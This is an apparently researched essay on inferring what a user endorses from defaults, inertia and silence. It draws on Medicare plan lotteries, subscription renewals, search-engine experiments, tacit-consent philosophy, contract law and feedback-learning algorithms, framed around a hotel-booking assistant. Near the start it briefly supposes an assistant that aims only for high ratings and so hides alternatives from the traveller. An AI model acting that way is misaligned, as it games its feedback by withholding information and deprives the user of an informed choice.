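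Satisfaction can also rest on a mistake. *Positive Illusions* (2005) reports that job seekers who overestimated how consistent their preferences had been ended up more satisfied. A traveller may also be satisfied only because she never heard about hotel 12. An assistant that aimed only for high ratings would have reason to hide the alternatives from her, which would make it impossible to find out whether she endorses her choice.

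Bernheim has a more basic objection to relying on reported well-being. At a party, Norma says she would be happier drinking wine but chooses a soft drink because she has to drive home. Her choice takes into account her concern about driving, which her answer about happiness leaves out. People weigh considerations differently when they answer a question than when they make a decision, so an observer who wants to know which option Norma would endorse should usually ask her to choose.

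### How to test for endorsement

The most direct test of whether the traveller endorses the hotel is to show her the alternatives without making her search, and see whether she keeps it. An assistant could read the other 37 entries, show her the three most promising hotels next to the one she booked, and offer to switch for free. It should also tell her anything she might have missed, such as the nightclub next door, because a choice made without that information is a very weak test of endorsement.

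Keeping the hotel isn't conclusive, since people often keep what they have just because they have it. The assistant can reduce this effect by asking her to choose again from a list of all four hotels that doesn't mark the one she booked. It also shouldn't pad the list with expensive hotels, because the shoppers in van Baal's experiment changed what they were willing to pay after seeing high prices.

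If she switches, she may still endorse having stopped when she did. To find out, the assistant has to tell her what she missed and how much further she would have had to search to find it, then ask whether she would stop at the same point next time. Telling her "There was a better hotel, 27 entries further down" is fairer than telling her only "There was a better hotel". To judge whether she endorses handing over the search, she needs different information, including which hotels the assistant looked at, how it ranked them and whether anyone paid it to recommend one.

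When the assistant asks also matters. If she books at eleven at night with free cancellation until noon, the assistant could show her the alternatives at breakfast, when she is rested and nobody is watching. If she looks through them and keeps the booking, that is much better evidence of endorsement than the booking itself. If she never opens the message, the assistant has no new evidence.

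## Why do people stay with what they are given?

The traveller never replied to the assistant's message about breakfast, so she paid 15 euros a day for it all week. There are several possible explanations:

- She wanted breakfast at that price.
- She didn't want it, but objecting was more trouble than it was worth.
- She never considered the question.
- She took the assistant's plan as advice and assumed there was a good reason for it.
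- She had no view at first, but by the second morning she had come to like it.

Economists call it inattention when someone fails to consider a decision at all. A traveller who thinks about cancelling breakfast but decides that saving 15 euros isn't worth the effort isn't inattentive in this sense.

### Making the default worse

Researchers can separate effort from inattention by making the default worse and seeing whether more people act. Suppose the default is worth v_d to someone, the best alternative is worth v*, and finding and arranging the alternative costs her c in effort. If effort is all that holds her back, she will change whenever

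v* − v_d > c

Suppose the assistant picks a hotel for the traveller, who could find one worth 90 to her at a search cost of 15. She would keep a default worth 80, because the better hotel is worth only 10 more, but she would replace a default worth 60. Now suppose instead that she opens one in ten of the assistant's messages, whatever they are about. She would then replace a bad default one time in ten, whether it was worth 60 or 20.

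How much she can lose depends on which explanation is right. If effort is the obstacle, she never loses more than 15, because she would switch before losing more. If she is inattentive, she may end up in a hotel worth 20 and lose 70. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) says that someone whose attention is random "may follow a default into oblivion". It would also be a mistake to give her a terrible default in the hope of making her choose for herself.

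The test can fail if the effort of switching away from the default varies too much between people. If switching is effortless for a few people but everyone else would give up thousands of euros to avoid it, making the default a few hundred euros worse won't change what anyone does. The test is therefore informative only when the default's value varies a lot compared with what people would plausibly give up to avoid switching.

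### Drug plans assigned by lottery

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, covers prescription drugs through private plans. For people with low incomes, the government pays the full premium of certain plans and assigns each new enrollee to one of them at random. Enrollees get a letter in advance and can choose another plan then or in any later month. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that 16% of new enrollees opted out before their cover began, and that after five years only 45% had ever chosen a plan for themselves.

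After five years, 55% of these people had never opted out of the plan the lottery gave them. Few of them can have stayed because it was their favourite. Most people had at least five free plans available, so the lottery would give about one in five or fewer their favourite. Even with only two plans, it would give only half of them their favourite.

People in Medicare drug plans tend to accept the default even when it means changing plans, so avoiding disruption probably isn't the main reason they stay. When a plan's premium rises above the subsidy, Medicare moves the people it had assigned there to another free plan, chosen at random, unless they object. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared people whose premiums fell just below the subsidy with people whose premiums fell just above it. Fewer than 1% changed plans when the default was to stay, compared with about 97% when the default was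 to move. Nearly all of those who moved did so passively, although they could have kept their old plan for a few dollars a month. Some may have moved because they didn't want to pay anything at all, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a quarter of the effect.

The random reassignments also let the researchers test whether people are more likely to make an active choice when the plan they are given fits them badly. Some people got a plan that covered the drugs they were already taking, and others got one that covered few of them. Those in the worst-fitting fifth of plans reduced their drug spending by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for everyone else who was reassigned. Yet they were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than people with the best-fitting plans.

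The response was also small among the tenth of enrollees whose available plans differed most. For them, a worst-fitting plan reduced drug spending by $1,112 a year, but the share who made an active choice rose only from 3.4% with the best fit to 7.6% with the worst. Going back to the old plan would have cost at most $72 a year. If a dollar of drugs is worth a dollar to the patient, effort can explain these figures only if 92.4% of people would give up more than $1,040 to avoid changing plans, 3.4% would give up nothing, and just 4.2% would give up an amount in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find this distribution implausible but can't rule it out.

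If people's costs were fixed and this lopsided, nearly everyone would either always choose a plan actively or never do so. The researchers tested this by comparing how 32,852 people whose plans had closed had joined the closed plan and the next one. Of these people, 26.5% had chosen actively on one occasion but not the other, compared with about 4% expected if costs were fixed. Even among those who had picked the closed plan themselves, only about a quarter picked its replacement. People's attention seems to vary over time, perhaps because of a reminder in the post or a new illness, and to depend little on how much is at stake.

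This is strong evidence against effort as the main explanation, but it has two weaknesses. The drop in drug spending may overstate the harm, because some patients switched to cheaper drugs that may have worked as well. If all drugs of the same type were perfect substitutes, the average loss from reassignment would be 2.1% instead of 6.4%. Some enrollees may also not have known that they could switch plans, and the data can't distinguish them from enrollees who weren't paying attention.

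### Who responds to the stakes?

The enrollees in this study were poorer and less healthy than most people, and other groups seem to respond more. *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, 2021) found that inattention was an important reason for staying in a drug plan, but that switching costs also played a role. An earlier version of the paper reported that people were more likely to consider their options when their old plan got worse, for instance by raising its premium. People in free plans never get a bigger bill, but they did find out at the pharmacy that their new plan didn't cover their drugs, so the lack of a bill can explain only part of the difference in response.

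*Sources of Inaction in Household Finance* (Andersen, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) found both kinds of behaviour among Danish homeowners. It examined who refinanced their mortgages between 2009 and 2017, when many could have saved money by moving to a lower interest rate. Danish borrowers can refinance even if their credit has deteriorated, as long as they don't borrow more, so lenders' refusals don't explain why so many did nothing.

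A fixed amount of effort was not the only obstacle that kept Danish households from refinancing. If it had been, no household would have passed up a large saving and later refinanced for the first time to get a smaller one, and their behaviour was far from fitting this rule. Andersen and colleagues estimate that middle-aged and wealthy households acted as if refinancing took a lot of effort, so they waited for a large saving. Older, poorer and less educated households were less likely to refinance in any given period, however much they could save.

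The Medicare result therefore probably applies best to people like the enrollees. When a wealthy homeowner leaves an expensive mortgage alone, an observer can infer a little about how much they dislike paperwork, but can't infer this about a household that rarely considers its mortgage.

### Subscriptions and replacement cards

Automatic renewal makes paying for another month the default. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied what happens when subscribers get a new payment card because the old one expired or was lost. They usually have to enter the new card's details to keep the service, so doing nothing leads to cancellation instead of renewal.

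Einav and colleagues used records from a large US card network to follow subscribers to ten services, which they could not name. They selected people whose cards changed 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up, and tracked them for two years. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a card change. One service lost more than 30% of its subscribers around the change.

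Spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully on the new card, so people hadn't generally stopped using the account, though some may have moved their subscriptions to another card. A change of taste is also an unlikely explanation, because the drop was about the same size whether the card changed after 6, 12 or 18 months.

Einav and colleagues used a model to estimate how much revenue depends on passivity. In the model, subscribers consider the service only in some months and cancel if it is no longer worth the price. On average, subscribers considered it in 18% of months, or about once every five or six months. The table shows the estimates for five of the services over ten simulated years. The subscription lengths leave out people who would never have cancelled.

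| Service | Chance of considering it in a given month | Average months subscribed | Average months if always attentive | Extra revenue from inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| C | 27% | 21.8 | 13.7 | 51% |
| A | 11% | 37.0 | 13.7 | 110% |
| I | 4.5% | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% |
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |

Inattention raised revenue by 87% on average across the ten services. A subscriber who keeps paying for service G probably still wants it, but most payments for service B come from people who would have cancelled if they had thought about it, so another month's payment is very weak evidence that a subscriber wants service B.

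Effort can also explain these cancellations. In a second model, subscribers pay attention every month but find it a nuisance to cancel. When their card changes, renewing becomes the nuisance instead. This model fits the data nearly as well, and under it, passivity raises revenue by 120% on average, with a range of 17% to 259%. A new card prompts people to think about the subscription and also reverses which choice takes effort, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, partly because a survey found that nearly 90% of people underestimated their spending on subscriptions.

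If effort matters, some of the people whose subscriptions lapsed when their card changed may have wanted to stay. Someone who mildly enjoys a streaming service may let it lapse because she doesn't feel like typing in 16 digits. A lapse therefore doesn't prove that a subscriber had stopped wanting the service, just as a renewal doesn't prove that she still wants it.

The researchers selected large services that bill monthly, and the results varied so much between them that the average is a poor guide to any other service. The revenue estimates also assume that the same people would have subscribed without automatic renewal. Einav and colleagues cite an experiment in which newspaper readers were less likely to subscribe when the subscription renewed automatically. Those readers seem to have partly anticipated that they would fail to cancel, so more people might sign up without automatic renewal,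 offsetting some of the lost revenue.

### Google users who tried Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) asked people which search engine they would choose, which is the kind of information subscription records don't include. They recruited 2,354 US computer users, who installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. They analysed the 1,461 who met their criteria and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of these used Google at the start.

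In one experiment, researchers asked a randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing. The researchers offered other Google users money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then asked them to choose. Of those who switched for the money, 33% kept Bing.

A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for only two days. About 81% accepted, and the researchers didn't remind them to switch back. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of searches fell to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers surveyed some of those who had stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep using it.

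In the first group, staying with the default matched stated choice because nearly everyone would have chosen the default anyway. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default. Suppose that of 100 Google users, 34 never reconsider and one or two of the 100 would choose Bing if asked. With Google as the default, probably none of the 34, and at most two, have the wrong search engine. If someone moves all 100 to Bing and they don't come to like it, the same inattention leaves about 33 with a search engine they wouldn't have chosen.

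An observer therefore can't judge how well a default suits people by how many keep it. What the person who set the default knew about users is better evidence, as with a well-sorted list of hotels. A default can also fit some people less well than others. When the researchers asked Bing users to choose a search engine, 14% moved to Google, though this group had only 32 people.

The Google users' stated choice also depended on whether they had tried Bing. By the end of the experiment, Bing's share of searches was 22% among everyone offered money to use it for two weeks, including those who refused, and 2.5% among those who had just been asked to choose. Of the people who stayed with Bing after the two weeks and answered a survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. So some people who said they wanted Google would have wanted Bing after using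 it.

The 42% includes both people who forgot to switch back and people who found it too much effort, but other results suggest that effort was a small part of it. An offer of just $1 gave Bing 31% of searches, so many users hardly cared which search engine they had. If the trouble of changing the settings had been keeping some of these people on Google, more of them should have switched when the researchers guided them through it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the switching cost at less than a cent per fortnight.

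Allcott and colleagues reject another possible explanation, that people ignore only the choices that matter little to them. Many users strongly preferred Google, and if they had paid attention when the choice mattered, they would have switched back promptly. Bing's share would then have been similar whether or not the researchers asked people to choose again, but more people stayed with Bing when they weren't asked.

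These results come from online survey takers who were using computers and were younger and better educated than average. The exact figures may not apply to phones, where switching could be harder. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer set out an experiment on iPhones for this reason, arguing that results from computers probably don't carry over. Search engines are also free and people use them every day, so they have many chances to notice that their default has changed, whereas someone who changes an obscure privacy setting may not see it again for years.

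### Advice, ownership and acquired tastes

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes three reasons why defaults work. People may take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, find it easier to keep, or feel that it is already theirs and be reluctant to give it up. An analysis of earlier experiments partly supported the idea that defaults are more effective when more of these reasons apply. *Why Default Nudges Work* tested the three against each other in an online experiment and found that the feeling of ownership drove people's choices.

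Neither advice nor ownership explains the Medicare results well. Someone who took the official letter as a recommendation might accept the plan without checking, even though Medicare picked it by lottery. But she would have less reason to trust the letter once the pharmacist told her the plan didn't cover her prescription. Ownership would make people want to keep their old plans, yet nearly all let Medicare move them, and only 0.5% went back within the year.

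An assistant's suggestion may seem more like advice than a pre-ticked box on a form does, but there is little evidence on defaults in conversation. In one experiment in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), people made an investment decision while talking to a conversational agent. In the more complex version of the task, 33 of 39 people chose the moderate-risk investment when it was the status quo, compared with 27 of 36 when the high-risk one was. This difference could easily be due to chance.

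Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani randomly chose some employees in Afghanistan to be enrolled automatically in a savings account linked to their salary, while others had to sign up (*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, 2018). Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50% to what employees saved. The researchers attribute most of this effect to the mental effort of working out a savings plan and to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate drawbacks and benefits. An employee with present bias may keep putting off the decision until next month, and the resulting loss can far outweigh the effort avoided.

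Automatic enrolment also changed how employees felt about saving and made them more likely to actively choose to save after the study ended. An observer who met one of these employees then might correctly conclude that she wanted to save, but should not infer that this was why she had stayed in the account from the start, because being in the account may have made her want to save.

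## When can silence be read as agreement?

The traveller's silence about breakfast might be evidence that she is happy to pay for it. It might also be consent, which would permit the assistant to charge her even if she is unhappy about it. Someone who keeps quiet about a plan may like it without consenting to it, or consent to it despite disliking it.

### How much does one silence show?

The assistant doesn't have to know why this particular traveller said nothing. It needs to know how often people who are content with a plan stay silent, and how often discontented people do. The rule for updating its earlier estimate is:

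odds of content after silence = odds before × P(silent if content) / P(silent if discontented)

The odds are the probability that she is content divided by the probability that she isn't. The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that a user is content, and that content users stay silent 95% of the time and discontented ones 80%. The likelihood ratio for silence is then about 1.19, so a silent response raises the probability that the user is content from 70% to about 73%. Out of 1,000 such users, 665 of the 700 who are content say nothing, and so do 240 of the 300 who are discontented. A firm could truthfully report that 90% of its users had raised no objection, although more than a quarter of those silent users were discontented.

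Now suppose the assistant invites objections and makes them easy, so that only 20% of discontented users stay silent. Then 60 of the 725 silent users are discontented, and silence raises the probability that a user is content from 70% to about 92%.

Silence can also count against a plan. Travellers who are content with a plan might usually write back to say thanks. If only 40% of them stay silent, compared with 80% of discontented travellers, silence lowers the probability that a traveller is content from 70% to 54%.

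Repeated silence can be weaker evidence than it seems. With the original figures, ten silences in a row would raise the 70% to 93% if they were independent. But suppose three-quarters of users never open the assistant's messages, whatever they think of the plan. These users have a low response propensity, meaning they are unlikely to respond visibly whether or not they are content. Suppose also that, among users who do open the messages, content ones stay silent 80% of the time and discontented ones 20%. The overall rates of silence are still 95% and 80%, so one silence still gives 73%. But ten unanswered messages about the same breakfast give only 71%, because about 98% of the users who have never replied by then are people who don't open messages, and their silence is unrelated to what they think of the breakfast.

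### Consenting by saying nothing

A company chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, that attendance is mandatory, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The philosopher A. John Simmons used this example in a 1976 article and again in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In his view, the members have tacitly consented, which gives the chairman a right to move the meeting and the members an obligation to attend.

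*A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes the article's definition of consent as giving someone else a right to act where normally only the consenter may. Consent doesn't require approval, so a board member who hates early meetings but stays silent because she is embarrassed to be the only one objecting has still consented. An observer would learn little about her preferences from her silence.

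Simmons gives five conditions for silence to count as consent:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for her.

If any of the first three conditions fails, she may be silent only because she misunderstood what was happening. The fourth would fail if board members could object only by doing a perfect back handspring, and the fifth if the chairman were also the local magistrate and would imprison objectors. Being nervous about speaking up, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, isn't enough to make either fail. Simmons concedes that one could call coerced consent genuine but not binding, though either way it creates no obligation.

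The concern behind the last two conditions goes back to David Hume's objection to John Locke. Locke had argued that people tacitly consent to a government by owning land in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when his only alternative is to leap into the sea. Hume also thought that a person can give implied consent only if he believes the matter depends on his choice, which is close to Simmons's first condition.

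Simmons quotes the passage about the peasant and adds that paying for people's travel wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they can't take their home, family and friends with them. Users face a milder version of this problem when they can refuse a change to an online service only by closing an account that holds ten years of their photographs.

Simmons also separates consent from behaviour that merely "implies" it. For instance, someone may act in a way that shows she would have consented if asked. An assistant with long records of a user's choices may often be able to predict this, but an accurate prediction doesn't give it the user's permission. Someone can also take on an obligation without consenting, as when a person joins a baseball game and has to accept the umpire's decisions. If the traveller eats the hotel's breakfast every morning, she ought to pay for it because that is fair,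 not because she was silent earlier.

Other philosophers require less before counting silence as consent. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) interprets Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which further evidence can rebut. On this view, the assistant might presume that the traveller agreed, but would have to drop that presumption if it learned that she never opened the message. In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defends an account of political consent as the absence of active dissent. An assistant that applied this account literally would count every unopened message as agreement, though the account may suit a theory of legitimate government.

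### "Unless I hear from you"

The assistant's breakfast message gave no deadline and didn't explain how to object. A better one would be: "I'd like to add breakfast for 15 euros a day. Reply 'no' by six tomorrow evening and I'll leave it out. Your room won't be affected." This covers the deadline, the means of objecting and the consequences. A ten-second countdown on the screen wouldn't give the user a reasonable amount of time to consider a week of charges.

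The wording of a message can't ensure that the traveller knows she has a decision to make. The philosopher Joseph Raz's definition of consent, quoted in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, allows consent by omission, but only if the person believes that her omission will change what someone else may or must do. A traveller who is asleep on a plane when the deadline passes doesn't believe this. A read receipt helps a little, but it shows only that the message was open on her phone.

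She could solve the problem by telling the assistant in advance, "If you don't hear from me within a day, go ahead with anything under 20 euros." She has then expressly agreed to a rule about her silence and accepted the risk of missing a message. The assistant still has to interpret the rule sensibly. Breakfast costs 15 euros a day but 105 euros for the week, and she may have meant the limit to apply to the total.

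### Where the law draws the line

In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), English judges had to decide whether a buyer can make silence count as acceptance by announcing that it will. Paul Felthouse had been negotiating to buy a horse from his nephew John. The uncle thought they had agreed on £30, and the nephew thought 30 guineas (£31 10s). The uncle offered to split the difference at £30 15s and wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine."

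The nephew never answered the letter, but he told the auctioneer who was selling his farm stock to keep the horse out of the sale. The auctioneer forgot and sold it for £33, and the uncle sued the auctioneer. The Court of Common Pleas ruled against the uncle. Mr Justice Willes accepted that the nephew "in his own mind" intended his uncle to have the horse, but the nephew had not told his uncle so or done anything to bind himself. The uncle had no right to make the nephew write back to avoid a sale.

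So the nephew's silence matched what he wanted but wasn't acceptance. The ruling is narrower than it appears, because the dispute was between the uncle and the auctioneer. Mr Justice Keating remarked that a case between uncle and nephew would probably have been more difficult.

The UN convention on international sales of goods has a similar rule. Article 18 reads in part, "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance" (reprinted in a digest of cases by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, 2004).

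European data protection law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people consent to the use of their data only through a clear affirmative act, and recital 32 excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. In its 2019 Planet49 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to place cookies on the entrant's device. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because an entrant might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box. Some entrants may have been happy with the cookies, but nobody could tell which ones from the ticks.

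The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a new Article 88a would bring cookies under the GDPR, and Article 88b would let people consent, refuse or object through automated signals. Someone could then set her answer once in her browser and say nothing to each website. If she had chosen the setting herself, her silence would be closer to the traveller's standing instruction than to a pre-ticked box.

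The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has cut both ideas from its version. A compromise text of 21 May 2026 dropped the relocation of the cookie rules, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and a text of 18 June dropped the browser signal, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet taken a position. In the meantime, websites' duties are unchanged, and consent must still be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, according to GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands*.

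### When past dealings give silence a meaning

US contract law recognises three exceptions to the general rule, set out in section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law. *Exceptions* (2016), from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, explains them. Under one of them, someone can accept an offer silently by taking the benefit of services that she could have refused and had reason to know were not free. The traveller who eats the breakfast is in roughly this position.

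Someone can also accept silently if the offer allows it and she intends her silence as acceptance. The nephew might have been bound under this exception, since he did mean to sell. Intention matters because silence has many possible causes and remains ambiguous even when the offer says it will count, as the legal scholar Williston explains in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*. New Mexico's jury instruction, *Acceptance; when silence is acceptance*, includes this requirement, but Virginia's manual for government technology contracts omits it in *Acceptance by silence*. Read literally, the manual would let a supplier bind a state agency by stating in the offer that silence counts as acceptance, as the uncle tried to do with his nephew.

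The remaining exception applies when people's past dealings make it reasonable to expect that anyone who doesn't want to accept will object. UNCITRAL describes a French case from 1999 in which a seller had filled a buyer's earlier orders without confirming them, so the seller's silence after a new order could indicate acceptance. In a New York case from 1992, the court found that the parties' history created a duty to object promptly, and it treated a delay in objecting as acceptance. In 1998, a Danish court declined to treat silence as acceptance between two parties who had never dealt with each other.

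Regular contact can also be a reason to read silence as agreement. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, a US seller failed to answer an order for meal, although its salesman had a chance every week to tell the buyer that it had refused the order. The court upheld a finding that the seller's delay was unreasonable and that its silence therefore counted as acceptance.

The likelihood-ratio rule helps explain why past dealings matter. If people in an established relationship normally speak up when they object, few who object will stay silent, so silence is strong evidence of agreement. They also know how the other side will read their silence, which largely meets Simmons's first condition.

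Suppose the assistant proposed breakfast on each of the traveller's last five trips. On two of them she replied "no", and on the other three she said nothing and ate it. If she says nothing on the sixth trip, her silence is some evidence that she agrees. If she had instead ignored all five messages and skipped all five breakfasts, an equally long history would show only that she ignores messages.

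### Trainers who withhold praise

An assistant can learn what a person's silence means from how she responds at other times. In an early study of this, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), people trained a cartoon dog to guard a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

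A trainer's silence can follow a wrong move, if the trainer gives the dog treats but never scolds it, or a right one, if the trainer only scolds. Loftin and colleagues classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's right moves and more than half of its wrong ones. Trainers mostly rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 sessions. They usually responded to both in 93, mostly just punished wrong moves in 6, and rarely responded at all in 3.

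The researchers recruited many of these volunteers from dog-training forums, and rewarding without punishing is a common way to train dogs. A longer paper, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), adds results from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In about 86% of their sessions, the workers usually responded to both right and wrong moves, so silence would mean different things from the two groups.

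In the researchers' model, a trainer says nothing with probability μ₊ when she thinks a move was right and μ₋ when she thinks it was wrong. She misjudges the move with probability ε. The chances of silence are then:

P(silence if right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence if wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mostly rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, is silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones. If the dog was 70% likely to be right, her silence lowers that probability to about 28%. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, silence raises it to about 93%. If a trainer is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves, it remains 70%.

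Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this model. The simpler one, SABL, has to assume a trainer's habit in advance, while I-SABL infers it. Once explicit rewards and punishments have shown which moves are right for some rats, I-SABL can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves for those rats, and use this to interpret her silence with other rats.

In the first user study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical score. SABL's advantage did not come from learning from silence, because it assumed that trainers were equally likely to be silent after right and wrong moves. In the second study, I-SABL, which could learn from silence, learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Only 26 people completed a session in that study, nearly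 all with dog-training experience, and the two algorithms took about equally long to get three-quarters of the task right.

Experiments with simulated trainers can test what happens when a learner makes the wrong assumption about a trainer's habit. The table shows the average number of steps learners needed to identify the right behaviour in a larger task.

| Trainer's habit | Learner knows the habit | Learner infers it | Learner ignores silence | Learner assumes the opposite |
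|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 65 | 69 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 51 | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence slowed learning, but misinterpreting it usually prevented learning. An assistant that doesn't know a user's habit is therefore safer treating her silence as uninformative than guessing what it means.

A rule about silence can also appear to work for reasons unrelated to what people mean by it. In *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 people judge moves in videos of Pac-Man. The teachers were silent about 30% of the time, and the software learned better when it took silence to mean "good". This held even for teachers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the moves in the videos were already better than random, so software that assumed every move was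 good also did better than software that assumed every move was bad. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the result. In terms of the likelihood-ratio rule, some of the benefit came from the starting odds.

Habits can also change over time. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) reports that trainers in the first dog study kept the same habit throughout the session in about 85% of cases. The most common change was from mostly rewarding to also punishing, perhaps because trainers began to single out mistakes once the dog had learned the task. Silence after a wrong move would then have become rarer, so an algorithm still relying on the old habit would have misread silence.

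These trainers knew they were teaching and had little to do except watch the dog. Someone using an assistant to book a hotel is usually thinking about the trip, so she is more likely to resemble the trainers in the three sessions with hardly any feedback. I-SABL needs some responses before it can interpret the silences between them, so it can't interpret the silence of a traveller who has never replied to a message.

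## Does accepting something once predict wanting it later?

The traveller has booked the Station Hotel on each of her last three visits to the same city, so an assistant can reasonably predict that she will book it again. But before booking it for her without asking, the assistant also needs to determine whether her bookings reflect a stable preference.

A preference is stable if the person ranks the same options the same way later, when they are displayed in a different order, and when the search cost is different. The options must also serve the same purpose, so wanting a different hotel when the children come along isn't a change of preference.

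A satisficer's bookings can change while her own ranking of the hotels stays the same, because she may book a different hotel when the site reorders the list or searching becomes more tiring. Choices in the experiment by Aguiar and colleagues also changed with the effort required, although the participants' tastes may not have changed.

Her ranking can also change while her bookings stay the same. Suppose the Station is worth 90 to her and the Park 80, and she books the first hotel on the list worth at least 70. The Station is listed first, so she books it. Then she becomes a lighter sleeper, and the Station's value to her falls to 75. She now prefers the Park, but she books the Station again because it is still listed first and still worth at least 70. An observer can't detect her change in preference from repeated bookings if the list stays the same.

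### Taste or habit?

Imagine a city with two hotels, A and B, where travellers have fixed tastes. Half of them choose A 90% of the time, and the other half choose B 90% of the time. In another city, travellers go by habit. Each repeats her last choice with probability 0.64 and otherwise picks at random, so nobody there prefers either hotel.

In either city, a traveller who chose A last time has an 82% chance of choosing it again. With fixed tastes, 90% of the people who chose A are those who usually choose it, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With habit, the chance is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. An assistant could therefore predict the next booking equally well in both cities, even though travellers in the habit city have no preference for it to discover.

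The assistant can tell the cities apart by assigning each person's first hotel at random. In the city where tastes are fixed, half the people it sends to A usually prefer B, so 50% of the group choose A next time, compared with 82% in the city where people choose by habit.

Longer records also help, but they can't distinguish habit from drifting tastes. Suppose each traveller in a third city always books her current favourite, but before every trip has a 36% chance of forgetting it and forming a new one at random. The table shows how likely a traveller is to choose A next, given what the assistant knows.

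| What the assistant knows | Fixed tastes | Habit | Drifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chose A last time | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| She chose A five trips ago, with no record since | 82% | 55% | 55% |
| She chose A four times in a row, then B | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| The assistant assigned her A at random last time | 50% | 82% | 50% |

After one stay at B, a traveller with fixed tastes usually returns to A, while a traveller with a habit usually stays with B. Habit and drifting tastes produce the same records however long the assistant watches, and only random assignment can separate them. A recent booking is good evidence of what a traveller wants if her tastes are drifting, but no evidence of a preference if she is booking out of habit. Even with drifting tastes, a stored preference would need an expiry date.

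Random assignment can show that one choice affects the next, but not why. A traveller might return to an assigned hotel out of habit, or because she learned by staying there that she liked it, as some Google users learned to like Bing.

### Why do shoppers buy the same brand again?

A temporary discount can partly substitute for random assignment, because it persuades people to buy a brand they would normally pass over. If they go back to their usual brand when the discount ends, their earlier loyalty probably reflected taste. If they keep buying the discounted brand at full price, the first purchase itself seems to have affected their later choices.

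Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, compared three reasons why a past grocery purchase might affect the next one. A shopper might buy the same brand again to avoid searching, because she has learned how good it is, or because buying it made her like it more, which they call loyalty. Their data fit loyalty but not search or learning.

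If they are right, a repeat purchase reflects what the shopper prefers now, but an earlier discount may have created that preference. If a different brand had been on sale, she might be loyal to that one instead.

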